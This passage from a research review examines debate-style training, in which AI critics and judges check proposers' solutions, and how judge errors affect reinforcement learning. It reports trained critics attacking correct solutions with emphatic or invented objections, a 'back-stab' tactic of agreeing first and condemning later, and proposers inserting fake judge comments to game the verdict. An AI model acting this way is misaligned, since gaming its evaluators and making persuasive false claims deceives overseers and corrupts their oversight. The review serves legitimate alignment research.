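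Elasky and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to how easy a fabrication is to expose. A judge can check an invented rule for a logic puzzle against several worked examples, but an invented trace of a program looks plausible to any reader who doesn't run the code. Of the fabricated objections to code that the researchers reviewed, 65% to 85% contained a faulty trace.

The judges' reasoning also differed between the two kinds of error. When they endorsed a wrong answer, they had mostly checked too little. On the logic puzzles, 89% to 100% of these errors came from accepting the proposer's rule and checking the answer only against that rule. Judges who rejected a correct answer had usually built a detailed but mistaken argument against it. Telling a judge to think harder might therefore reduce missed flaws without making it less likely to uphold an invalid objection.

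All of these figures come from ordinary models prompted to act as critics, and the prompt for code told them to agree with any reasonable solution. None had been trained over thousands of rulings to raise objections that its judge would uphold. A trained critic may raise more spurious objections, and it may also word them in ways that make the judge more likely to uphold them. The measured rates therefore describe critics at the start of training.

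The measured rates also depend on whether the answer key is right. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the team found that judges endorsed wrong programs 90% of the time in debates and 30% of the time when they saw only the answer. Much of the problem came from the tasks themselves. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the hidden test required nine, so a judge that correctly accepted ten was marked wrong. The team audited the whole set and flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

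### How well people rule on technical arguments

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people in the judge's role. Expert programmers received a coding problem, a proposed solution, and a language model's argument that the solution was right or wrong. They decided whether the argument was accurate about the solution and, if it wasn't, explained what was wrong with the argument.

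On the accept-or-reject decision, the experts had an F1 score of 0.890, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, had 0.970. F1 combines both kinds of error into one number, but since there were 319 correct and 633 flawed arguments, the experts can have accepted at most about 12% of the flawed ones and rejected at most about 20% of the correct ones, and the two rates can't both be that high. If their mistakes split evenly between the two kinds, the false-acceptance rate a was about 6% and the false-rejection rate b about 11%, which would make the experts excellent judges, with J at 0.83.

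The experts did much worse at saying what was wrong. They identified the problem in 59.6% of flawed arguments, but in only 26.4% of those that reached the right verdict on the solution for the wrong reasons. Even the best model identified the problem in only 40.1% of the latter. A critic that correctly calls a program broken but points to the wrong line makes this kind of argument. Its objection is spurious because the flaw it names isn't there, and experts who can't see what is wrong with the objection will presumably uphold it fairly often. Their *a* for such objections could be several times the 6% average.

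These low scores partly reflect how hard it is to describe an error consistently. A language model decided whether two descriptions matched, and Recchia and colleagues note that the human experts often disagreed with each other. The arguments included defences of solutions as well as criticisms, so the error rates for criticisms alone could differ.

Good results on short programs may not carry over to other fields, either. In the same study, a clinician checked AI-written answers to medical questions that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The clinician's F1 score was 0.548, and they named the error in 34.4% of the flawed answers. They checked the answers without seeing any objections, so a helpful critic might well have improved these results.

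### Disputes with no answer key

Running a program can settle an argument about whether it works. An objection such as "this experiment wouldn't tell us much even if it succeeded" is harder to settle, and people may not agree on whether it is true. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on a related task, in which experienced AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

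Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Some of the early disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading the proposal. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

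On those pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

None of these numbers measures a or b, because the test concerns proposals, not objections, but they can give a sense of scale. If the human preference is the truth and a judge errs equally in both directions, agreement of 77% corresponds to a J of 0.54, and 60% to 0.20. The 53% from before the discussion corresponds to 0.06, which would leave almost no room for payoffs that reward honesty.

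The higher human figure also depends on excluding close calls, which someone judging real objections has to rule on. But a real judge might have more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

### Why a stricter judge makes the other error more often

A judge that upholds too many spurious objections can demand more proof, but it will then reject more valid ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for reading radar signals, describes this trade. Suppose that reading an objection leaves the judge with a single score for how convincing it is. Scores for spurious objections follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for valid objections follow the same curve, moved up by d. The judge upholds every objection that scores above some threshold c.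 Then

a = 1 − Φ(c) and 1 − b = Φ(d − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A hypothetical judge with d = 1.5 and a threshold of 0.99 upholds 16% of spurious objections and 69% of valid ones. (For comparison, Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts on code answers imply a separation between right and wrong answers of about 1.4 under consultancy and 2.1 with a critic.) Raising the threshold to 2.05 cuts these rates to 2% for spurious objections and 29% for valid ones. Out of 100 valid and 900 spurious objections, the stricter judge upholds 126 fewer spurious ones and 40 fewer valid ones.

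The table shows several thresholds for this judge. The range for t, from a to 1 − b, is where being honest benefits the critic. The workable penalties are calculated assuming no submission fee.

| a | Valid objections upheld | Range for t | J | Workable penalty, as a multiple of R | Valid share of upheld objections if p = 10% | The same if p = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.0 to 14 | 17% | 91% |
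| 23% | 77% | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 3.4 | 28% | 95% |
| 16% | 69% | 0.16 to 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.19 to 2.3 | 33% | 96% |
| 5% | 44% | 0.05 to 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.79 | 50% | 98% |
| 2% | 29% | 0.02 to 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 62% | 99% |

A stricter judge is more likely to reject a valid objection if the flaw is hard to verify. If d is only 0.5 for such flaws, the same tightening cuts the chance that the judge upholds the objection from 31% to 6%.

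Only a larger d reduces both errors. A judge with d = 2.5 can hold a at 2% and still uphold 67% of valid objections. Opus 4.5's rulings on the logic puzzles show the difference between moving the threshold and having better evidence. When it saw only the answer, it endorsed 41% of wrong answers and rejected 35% of correct ones. After the proposer argued its case, those rates were 70% and 4%. One error rose by about 30 points and the other fell by about as much, so J stayed at about 0.25. With a critic in the debate, the rates were 47% and 1%, and J was 0.52.

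Designers can't set c directly in a real judge, and instructions are an imprecise substitute. Elasky and colleagues had warned their code judges that a proposer's defence of its own work may be biased, and had required a concrete failing input before the judge could call a program wrong. When they removed these and similar instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score with a critic barely changed. The critic's measured advantage therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Under the same change, gpt-oss-20B scored lower in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed. A designer who rewrites a prompt to make the judge stricter should measure both error rates again.

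### Strict or lenient?

A moderate threshold usually works better for training a critic than either extreme, as long as the designer can choose the penalty to match. The range for t has width J, which is greatest where the two bell curves cross, at c = d/2. When d is 1.5, both error rates there are 23%. Tightening the threshold from that point to a = 16% barely narrows the range, but at a = 2% the range is only half as wide.

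Honest criticism can still earn the most reward under the strict judge, but the payoffs have to change with the threshold. For the critic to object whenever its credence is above 50%, the penalty must be about 0.74R when a is 16% and about 0.18R when a is 2%. If the penalty instead equals the reward at both settings (t = 0.5), the critic still behaves sensibly when a is 16%. At 2%, it loses on average even when it reports a flaw it is certain of, because the judge upholds such reports only 29% of the time. The strict setting also halves what the critic gains from checking a suspicion, and training needs about four times as many rulings to detect that gain.

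Strictness is more useful when the designer can't impose much of a penalty. If the only penalty for objecting is a fee worth 5% of the reward, t is 0.05, and inventing flaws is profitable with the judge whose a is 16% but not with the judge whose a is 2%. Strictness also helps someone who has little time and wants to read only the upheld objections. When one objection in ten is valid, the strict setting raises the valid share of upheld objections from 33% to 62%.

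Choosing the judge that makes the fewest mistakes can lead a designer astray. The threshold that minimises the total number of mistakes depends on how many of the objections are valid:

c = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d.

If p is 10%, this gives a very strict judge that upholds 24% of valid objections and 1% of spurious ones. If p is 85%, about what Qwen3.5-122B managed as a critic on code, the judge upholds 97% of valid objections and 66% of spurious ones. A judge that mostly defers to a critic that is mostly right will usually be right too, which may partly explain why the judges in these experiments did so well with strong critics.

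But a judge with a = 66% is a poor one to train against. If the reward and penalty are equal, the critic gains by objecting to everything. As it learns to do this, p falls, and the lenient threshold also stops being accurate. A designer who picks a judge by testing it on an untrained critic's objections is therefore likely to pick one too lenient for training.

The proposer's training can favour a judge that upholds objections readily. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer is the worse error, because it rewards the proposer for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. The argument is sound for the proposer, but if the critic gains what the proposer loses, rejecting a correct answer after an attack also rewards the critic for a spurious objection. If one ruling sets both rewards, the threshold for upholding objections has to be a compromise.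 If the judge reported a score instead of a verdict, the designer could apply a lower threshold to the proposer's reward and a higher one to the critic's, although the two rewards would then no longer add up to a constant.

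## What does training do with a judge's mistakes?

The error rates in the previous section come from judges assessing critics that no one had trained against them. Training puts thousands of objections before the same judge and adjusts the critic after each batch, so the judge's errors could average out or build up. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied this question for models that solve problems under an unreliable automatic checker. They found that if the checker is better than chance, its errors slow training but don't change its end result.

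### Why only the sign of J matters

Suppose a model answers the same problem many times, and a share s of its answers are wrong. The checker rewards a wrong answer with probability a and a right one with probability 1 − b, so right answers earn J more on average. Group relative policy optimisation, the training algorithm described earlier, divides this difference by the spread of rewards within the group, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

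ds/dt = −η (J/σ) s²(1 − s)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

The product s(1 − s) appears twice. It appears once because training compares right and wrong answers to the same problem, and there is little to compare when nearly all the answers are of one type. It appears again because the model computes its probabilities from underlying scores, and a given change in score moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near 0.5. Progress is therefore fastest on problems the model gets right about half the time.

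Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, it doesn't systematically change, and if J is negative, it rises until every answer is wrong. The size of J affects only the speed of the change. Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as much training as a perfect one.

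There are two exceptions. First, a model that never produces a right answer can't learn to, because the checker has nothing to reward. A critic that never detects a certain kind of flaw would have the same problem. Second, many training runs penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. With this penalty, s settles between zero and its original level, and a lower J leaves it higher, so noise does affect the endpoint.

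To test the theory, the team trained a small language model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test verdicts. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were as follows.

| a | b | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
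| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, because the team stopped every run while the noisy ones were still behind. The collapse at J = −0.1 is steeper than one would expect from such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the training software contributed by giving zero reward to answers that ran over the length limit.

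Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that made only false acceptances gave worse results than the one that made only false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas favour the checker that did worse. The start of training explains the difference better. About 87% of the answers were wrong at that point, so a checker that accepted 70% of wrong answers produced very noisy rewards. The equation then gives σ = 0.44 for that checker and 0.19 for the other, which makes early learning more than twice as fast with the checker that made only false rejections. A critic whose early objections are mostly spurious would presumably also learn faster from a judge with a low a than from one with a low b.

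### Errors that repeat

Randomly flipped verdicts tend to average out, but real checkers repeat their mistakes. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such repeated errors affect training and preregistered the main analyses.

Zhang trained a small code model on 250 short Python tasks under two rewards. One came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other from roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same. Reward during training was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the two models' final scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points.

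Training didn't amplify the errors either. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the stricter tests stayed flat in two of three model families and fell slightly in the third. In two of the families, runs twice as long also showed no growth, although the test in one of them could have missed a modest rise.

The leaked reward was very unevenly spread across tasks, however. Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and flagged 77 tasks where the original tests passed programs that the stricter tests failed. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Some of the stricter tests were themselves faulty, so failing them did not always mean a program was wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases from the main model and confirmed a real bug in 48%.

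These wrong programs persisted in two of the families, although the equation predicted that they would die out because the test suite's overall J was well above zero. They persisted because a wrong program that passes the tests always gets the same reward as a right one. Between those two programs J is effectively zero, whatever its average over all programs, so training doesn't favor either.

The wrong programs didn't spread, probably because they had little in common. A program that gets past three weak tests on one task is useless on the next. The largest group of confirmed errors came from a single task, and all 55 programs in it were different. Zhang also found that untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. The models apparently kept making their old mistakes where the tests missed them, rather than learning a general trick for passing weak tests. These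 were small models on short tasks, and a larger model might find such a trick.

### When the error depends on the argument

Rad and colleagues' equation applies to a critic if objections take the place of answers and s is the share of objections that are spurious. Their full model allows for several kinds of right and wrong answer, but all the wrong kinds have the same chance of reward, a, and all the right kinds have the same chance, 1 − b. When J is positive, the wrong kinds become more equal in frequency as they die out, and none takes over.

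That assumption fails for a critic because a judge's chance of upholding a spurious objection depends on how the critic argues it, and the critic can learn to argue differently. This error is exploitable, whereas the chance of a random error depends only on whether the objection is valid, so the critic cannot make one more likely by changing its argument.

Suppose a critic raises four kinds of objection, and the judge upholds them at these rates:

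| Kind of objection | Chance of being upheld |
|---|---|
| Valid and easy to check | 90% |
| Valid and hard to check | 40% |
| Spurious but polished | 60% |
| Spurious and crude | 5% |

If half of the valid objections are hard to check and a tenth of the spurious ones are polished, the judge upholds 65% of all valid objections and 10.5% of all spurious ones, so J is about 0.55. By the equation, that is more than enough for training to succeed.

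But polished objections earn twelve times as much reward as crude ones, so training replaces the crude ones. Once it has replaced them all, a is 60% and J is 0.05, though the judge would still rule on any given objection as before.

This calculation keeps the mix of valid objections fixed, since the critic can't choose which flaws a piece of work has. If the work has a flaw that is easy to check, reporting it is still the best policy, because the judge accepts such reports 90% of the time and polished falsehoods 60% of the time. If the only real flaw is hard to check, a polished falsehood does better from the start, with 60% acceptance against 40%. If the work has no flaw and silence earns nothing, a polished falsehood is again the best option.

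The second case can look like success for a while. Suppose that at first half of the critic's objections to such work are valid, 5% are spurious but polished and 45% are crude. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by e^u, where u is its chance of being upheld, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. (This is a simplified update rule, so a round doesn't correspond to any particular number of real training steps.)

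| Round | Valid | Polished | Crude | J | Objections upheld | Spurious share of upheld objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.30 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 70% | 19% | 11% | 0.00 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 57% | 42% | 2% | −0.18 | 48% | 53% |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 0% | −0.20 | 57% | 89% |

In the first five rounds, the crude objections disappear faster than the polished ones spread, so the critic becomes more accurate. Its accuracy peaks when J reaches zero and then falls, while its reward keeps rising. A developer who measured accuracy only at round 5 would conclude that training was working, and one who watched only the reward would never see a problem. The last column gives an earlier warning, since the spurious share of upheld objections is already growing while the spurious share of all objections is still falling. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses the general pattern,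 in which a checker's acceptance rate and the share of wrong outputs among those it accepts can rise together.

A penalty for rejected objections doesn't solve this. By the average rates, any break-even probability t between 0.105 and 0.65 should reward honesty. But at t = 0.5, the critic gains by raising the polished falsehood and loses by reporting the real flaw that is hard to check. No value of t works for both, because it would have to be above 0.60 to discourage the falsehood and below 0.40 to reward reporting the flaw.

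### What experiments with exploitable errors found

Most of the experiments suggesting that training can tolerate a judge's mistakes used random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that flipping up to 15% of verdicts during training on programming tasks did little harm to performance. It drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, and it notes that its controlled experiments do not cover a checker's persistent blind spots.

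Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such blind spots on purpose. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known, and made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy stopped improving too early and ended at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. With an accurate checker, final accuracy was 85.6%. These figures come from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

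The two words did different damage because the model behaved differently when it used them. It could write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly. When it wrote "python", it produced imitation code and made up the output, so each reward also reinforced a bad way of solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by scoring answers against the true standard and comparing those that contain the trigger with the model's other answers. Triggers that were common at the start and appeared in worse answers caused collapse. Rare triggers of that type tended to fade before the model learned to exploit them.

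A confident tone might work like "Certainly" for a critic. It can accompany both valid and invalid objections, but if it guarantees success, being right earns the critic no additional reward. A polished false objection is closer to "python", because it replaces a valid one.

The error rates before training predicted the result poorly. In another test, the checker accepted answers close enough to the correct number, and within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. The researchers then halved the accepted range to cover only answers above the correct number, or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-acceptance rate, but the results after training were worse, probably because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

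False rejections did less harm, as long as the model could avoid them. When a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it otherwise would have. A critic might likewise find wording that gets a valid objection accepted. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything in some domain, the model can't learn anything there. Flaws that the judge can't verify would be such a domain, since rewording the objection wouldn't help.

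Language-model judges have exploitable errors that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and after training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of the ten training runs on one set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs at first. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reaches a similar result with a checker whose true verdicts are known exactly. A measure that weighted the checker's errors by their influence on the training updates predicted the damage, but the overall error rate didn't.

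A judge's errors can also change because the models it judges get better. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that checked answers without a reference solution. Its false-acceptance rate was 32% on wrong answers from weaker models and 83% on those from stronger ones. None of the models were trained against the checker in that experiment, so the stronger models' mistakes were apparently just harder to spot.

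### Can corrected rewards undo the errors?

As explained earlier, a designer who knows a and b can adjust the rewards so that the judge's errors cancel out on average. Cai and colleagues do this by replacing the judge's ruling r, which is 1 for "upheld" and 0 for "rejected", with

(r − a)/(1 − a − b).

A valid objection then earns 1 on average and a spurious one 0, as they would from a perfect judge.

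The proof assumes that both rates are the same for every response and that nothing about a response affects the verdict except whether it is right. The four kinds of objection violate both assumptions. The table shows the average reward for each kind if the designer corrects with the starting rates (a = 10.5%, b = 35%) and if the designer measures the rates again after polished objections have replaced the crude ones (a = 60%, b = 35%).

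| Kind of objection | Reward with the starting rates | Reward with the updated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and easy to check | 1.46 | 6.0 |
| Valid and hard to check | 0.54 | −4.0 |
| Spurious but polished | 0.91 | 0.0 |
| Spurious and crude | −0.10 | −11.0 |

With the starting rates, valid objections earn an average reward of exactly 1 and spurious ones exactly 0, as intended. But a polished spurious objection earns 0.91, more than a valid objection that is hard to check. As the critic shifts towards polished objections, the average reward for spurious objections rises from 0 to 0.91.

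Measuring the rates again removes the reward for polished falsehoods, but only by penalizing honest objections that are hard to check. Valid objections still earn 1 on average, because the easily checked ones earn 6 and the others lose 4. The rewards for single rulings are also extreme now, at +8 for "upheld" and −12 for "rejected", which makes training very noisy.

No choice of a and b avoids this. As long as the estimated J is positive, the formula keeps the kinds of objection in the same order, so the kind the judge upholds most often gets the highest average reward. If J has become negative, as in the later rounds of the example, the designer could reward rejections instead, but then crude objections would get the highest average reward because the judge rejects them 95% of the time.

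Cai and colleagues' second method, which needs only b, has the same weakness. It multiplies the training update by b for each upheld response and by b − 1 for each rejected one. When b is 35%, the average multiplier is −0.25 for a valid objection that is hard to check and −0.05 for a polished falsehood, so training discourages the valid objection more.

The corrections work for the errors they were designed for. Cai and colleagues even tested them with a checker that wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, the checker wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers in every format, so the model could not get more of them accepted by changing format.

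Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections leave a bias when a verdict depends on style, and they recommend also making the checker harder to fool in that case. Gupta and Joshi report that no one has tested either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. In a related test, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, the second correction failed even when given the true error rates.

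Occasional accurate rewards may help more than corrected ones. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and an accurate one. When they used the accurate checker in one step out of ten, learning was delayed instead of stagnating early. To prevent collapse, they had to use it in every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

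## Do trained critics learn to persuade instead of being right?

The polished and crude objections in the last section were made up to illustrate the arithmetic. In 2026, two teams trained real critics on competition mathematics, with language models as judges. Both critics learned to attack correct solutions in emphatic language, but the proposer in each experiment still got better at mathematics.

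An earlier result looked more encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to win debates made the judge more accurate. The models debated questions about short stories, which the judge could see only through quotations the debaters chose to reveal. But each debater had to argue for one of two given answers, so the experiment couldn't show what a critic does when it finds nothing wrong.

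### A critic that agreed first and attacked later

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that they did not train. In the shorter version of the game, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded once. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again. The players could reason privately before the solution and the first critique, but each piece of text, private or visible, was limited to 768 tokens, or about 550 words.

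In the longer game, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, repeating that it was incomplete and fell short of a full proof. MATH problems require an answer, not a full proof. Wells and colleagues also doubt that they defined the judge's three possible verdicts well, and vague definitions may have helped the critic's objection succeed.

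The critic in the longer game learned a second trick, which the team calls a "back-stab". In its first turn, it said the solution appeared correct. The proposer then used its only reply, and in the final turn the critic declared the same solution incorrect. Measuring honesty by how often the critic conceded in its first turn would have made it seem to be improving.

The team also ran the experiment with a judge as capable as the debaters, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its verdicts were nearly perfect at the start of training. The same behaviour still developed, but more slowly, and the judge rejected fewer correct solutions. Wells and colleagues attribute the behaviour more to the rules of the game than to the judge. The critic always gains from a rejection, as the payoff analysis earlier showed, and it also speaks last. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks.

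This evidence is weak on its own because the published curves come from a single random seed and the model could already solve most of the problems. The team also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. The extra effort could have inflated the proposer's gains, but it doesn't explain the critic's behaviour, especially since the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

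### What happened with and without a word limit

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose votes set the critic's reward. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques.

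The team then introduced the word limits mentioned earlier, with a penalty that grew the further the critic went over them. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The table shows what it learned under different conditions.

| Condition | What the critic learned to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | Write longer and longer critiques | Won almost every debate; proposer's accuracy collapsed |
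| 150 words | Use bold text and aggressive, emphatic language | Sometimes dominated; proposer's accuracy stayed stable |
| Shorter limits | Point out skipped steps and unsupported claims; quibble over the problem's wording | Judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before |
| Weakened judge | Invent quotations; claim that the proposer had misread the problem; use bold text and capitals | Judge was easily swayed |

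The critic did learn to find flaws. In one transcript, from about two thirds of the way through training, the problem was to minimize the product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer found a lower bound for one of the sums and assumed the sum could equal it. The critic explained in a few sentences that no positive numbers reach that bound, because the relevant cubic equation has only one real root at that value. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

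In a transcript from slightly earlier in training, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, but the critic accused it of applying the geometric-sequence condition inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. In both critiques, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its instructions. It used the phrase with the same confidence whether or not there was an error, so readers can't use the phrase to tell whether a critique is correct.

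For the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the model's private reasoning and made it explain its verdict in fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve a problem by itself. The critic then mostly bluffed. Almost all of its valid objections were to places where the proposer had copied something incorrectly, which a judge can confirm by comparing two lines. A text search would expose an invented quotation just as easily, but this judge often believed the critic.

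### The reward overrode the instructions

The critic ended up attacking correct solutions even though its prompt told it to confirm them and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the critic's role. The judge's prompt didn't prevent the attacks either, although it told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic might object to correct work.

Kenton and colleagues also tried harmful instructions. They told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Training removed this behaviour, and the proposer's peak accuracy was close to that of a normally prompted one. But a critic told to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict was still inventing arithmetic errors late in training.

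The reward explains both results. Solving the problem was apparently the easiest way for the proposer to win, so following the instruction to be wrong lowered its reward. The critic's fabrications won votes, so training didn't penalize them. A model is therefore likely to keep following an instruction to be honest only while honesty earns at least as much reward as the alternatives.

### Why persuasion was easy to learn

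When a solution is correct, the critic has no true objection to find, so it can raise its reward only through persuasion. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 article from ICLR Blogposts, describes a similar situation in an earlier study, which had concluded that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. But in that study's reading-comprehension task, 86% to 88% of the story extracts were too short to settle the question, so the model could hardly learn to be right. With a newer model and some corrections, the reward hacking disappeared in the one version the article re-examined.

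Lack of ability may also have contributed in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, where the critic had only a few hundred words to look for a flaw. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for Kenton and colleagues' critic, which could reason at length and learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the team rewarded it directly for doing so.

Persuasive tricks also work on many different problems. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the problems, a proposer trained without a critic carried its skill at convincing the judge over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics. They suggest that the judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. In Zhang's study, by contrast, a faulty program that passed the tests on one task was useless on the next. A critic can call a flaw catastrophic in any critique,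 so each time this works, the critic becomes more likely to try it on other problems.

### Why the proposer improved anyway

Kenton and colleagues compared the proposer's best accuracy on new problems under three kinds of reward. Accuracy reached 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, 74.7% when a critic took part, and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between rewards from the judge alone and rewards from the answer key.

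The difference after peak accuracy matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell as training continued, while its reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to write comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. In one winning solution to a counting problem, the proposer answered 128, overlooked when the last item might arrive, and added remarks that the imaginary critic could find no flaws. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run. With a critic, the proposer didn't learn to write such comments, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

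In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, even as the judge was rejecting more correct solutions. With the weak judge, the final results for both versions of the debate fell between those for training on the judge's verdict alone and those for training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, all four methods did about equally well.

A proposer can improve under a biased judge because training compares each solution's reward with the average of its group. If the critic makes the judge harsher towards every solution, the group's average falls too, so most of the harshness cancels out.

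Suppose that 90% of solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. After the critic has learned to attack everything, the judge accepts 40% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are made up.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 95% | 40% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 50% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 90.5% | 45.5% |
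| Proposer's gain from being correct | 45 points | 35 points |

The judge is now wrong more often than right, but the proposer has lost less than a quarter of its incentive to be correct. An experimenter who looked only at the proposer's accuracy would barely notice the change, even though the critic now wins 60% of its attacks on correct work.

If the critic won every vote, the last row would fall to zero and the proposer would learn nothing from the verdicts. The runs without a word limit came close to this. A zero would explain why accuracy stopped rising, but not why it collapsed. The few votes the proposer still won may have rewarded it for something other than being right. Training the critic may also have damaged the proposer, because both roles used the same weights.

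The accuracy gain of about two percentage points deserves some caution. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning could account for part of the delay in reward hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

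### How far the two teams disagree

Wells and colleagues report that accuracy improved alongside judge hacking, while Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduces reward hacking. The accounts differ partly because they focus on different players. Kenton's team mostly compares debate with a proposer that faces the judge alone and is free to hack it, whereas Wells and colleagues track how the critic affects the judge. But the results also differ, since the judge's reliability fell in Wells and colleagues' experiment and held up in Kenton and colleagues'.

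Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems. The Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by keeping its reasoning short. An easy dataset would worsen the critic's incentives, because when nearly every solution is correct, the critic can rarely earn a reward without raising a spurious objection.

Critique length probably matters at least as much as having the last word. Wells and colleagues allowed roughly 550 words per turn, almost four times the highest limit in the other experiment. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, their critic also came to dominate the judge on hard problems and with better models. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind experiment and the judge stayed reliable.

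The teams nearly agree on the central point. Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the designer restricts the players. They add that their own restriction, a 150-word limit, may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

### The defence-lawyer argument

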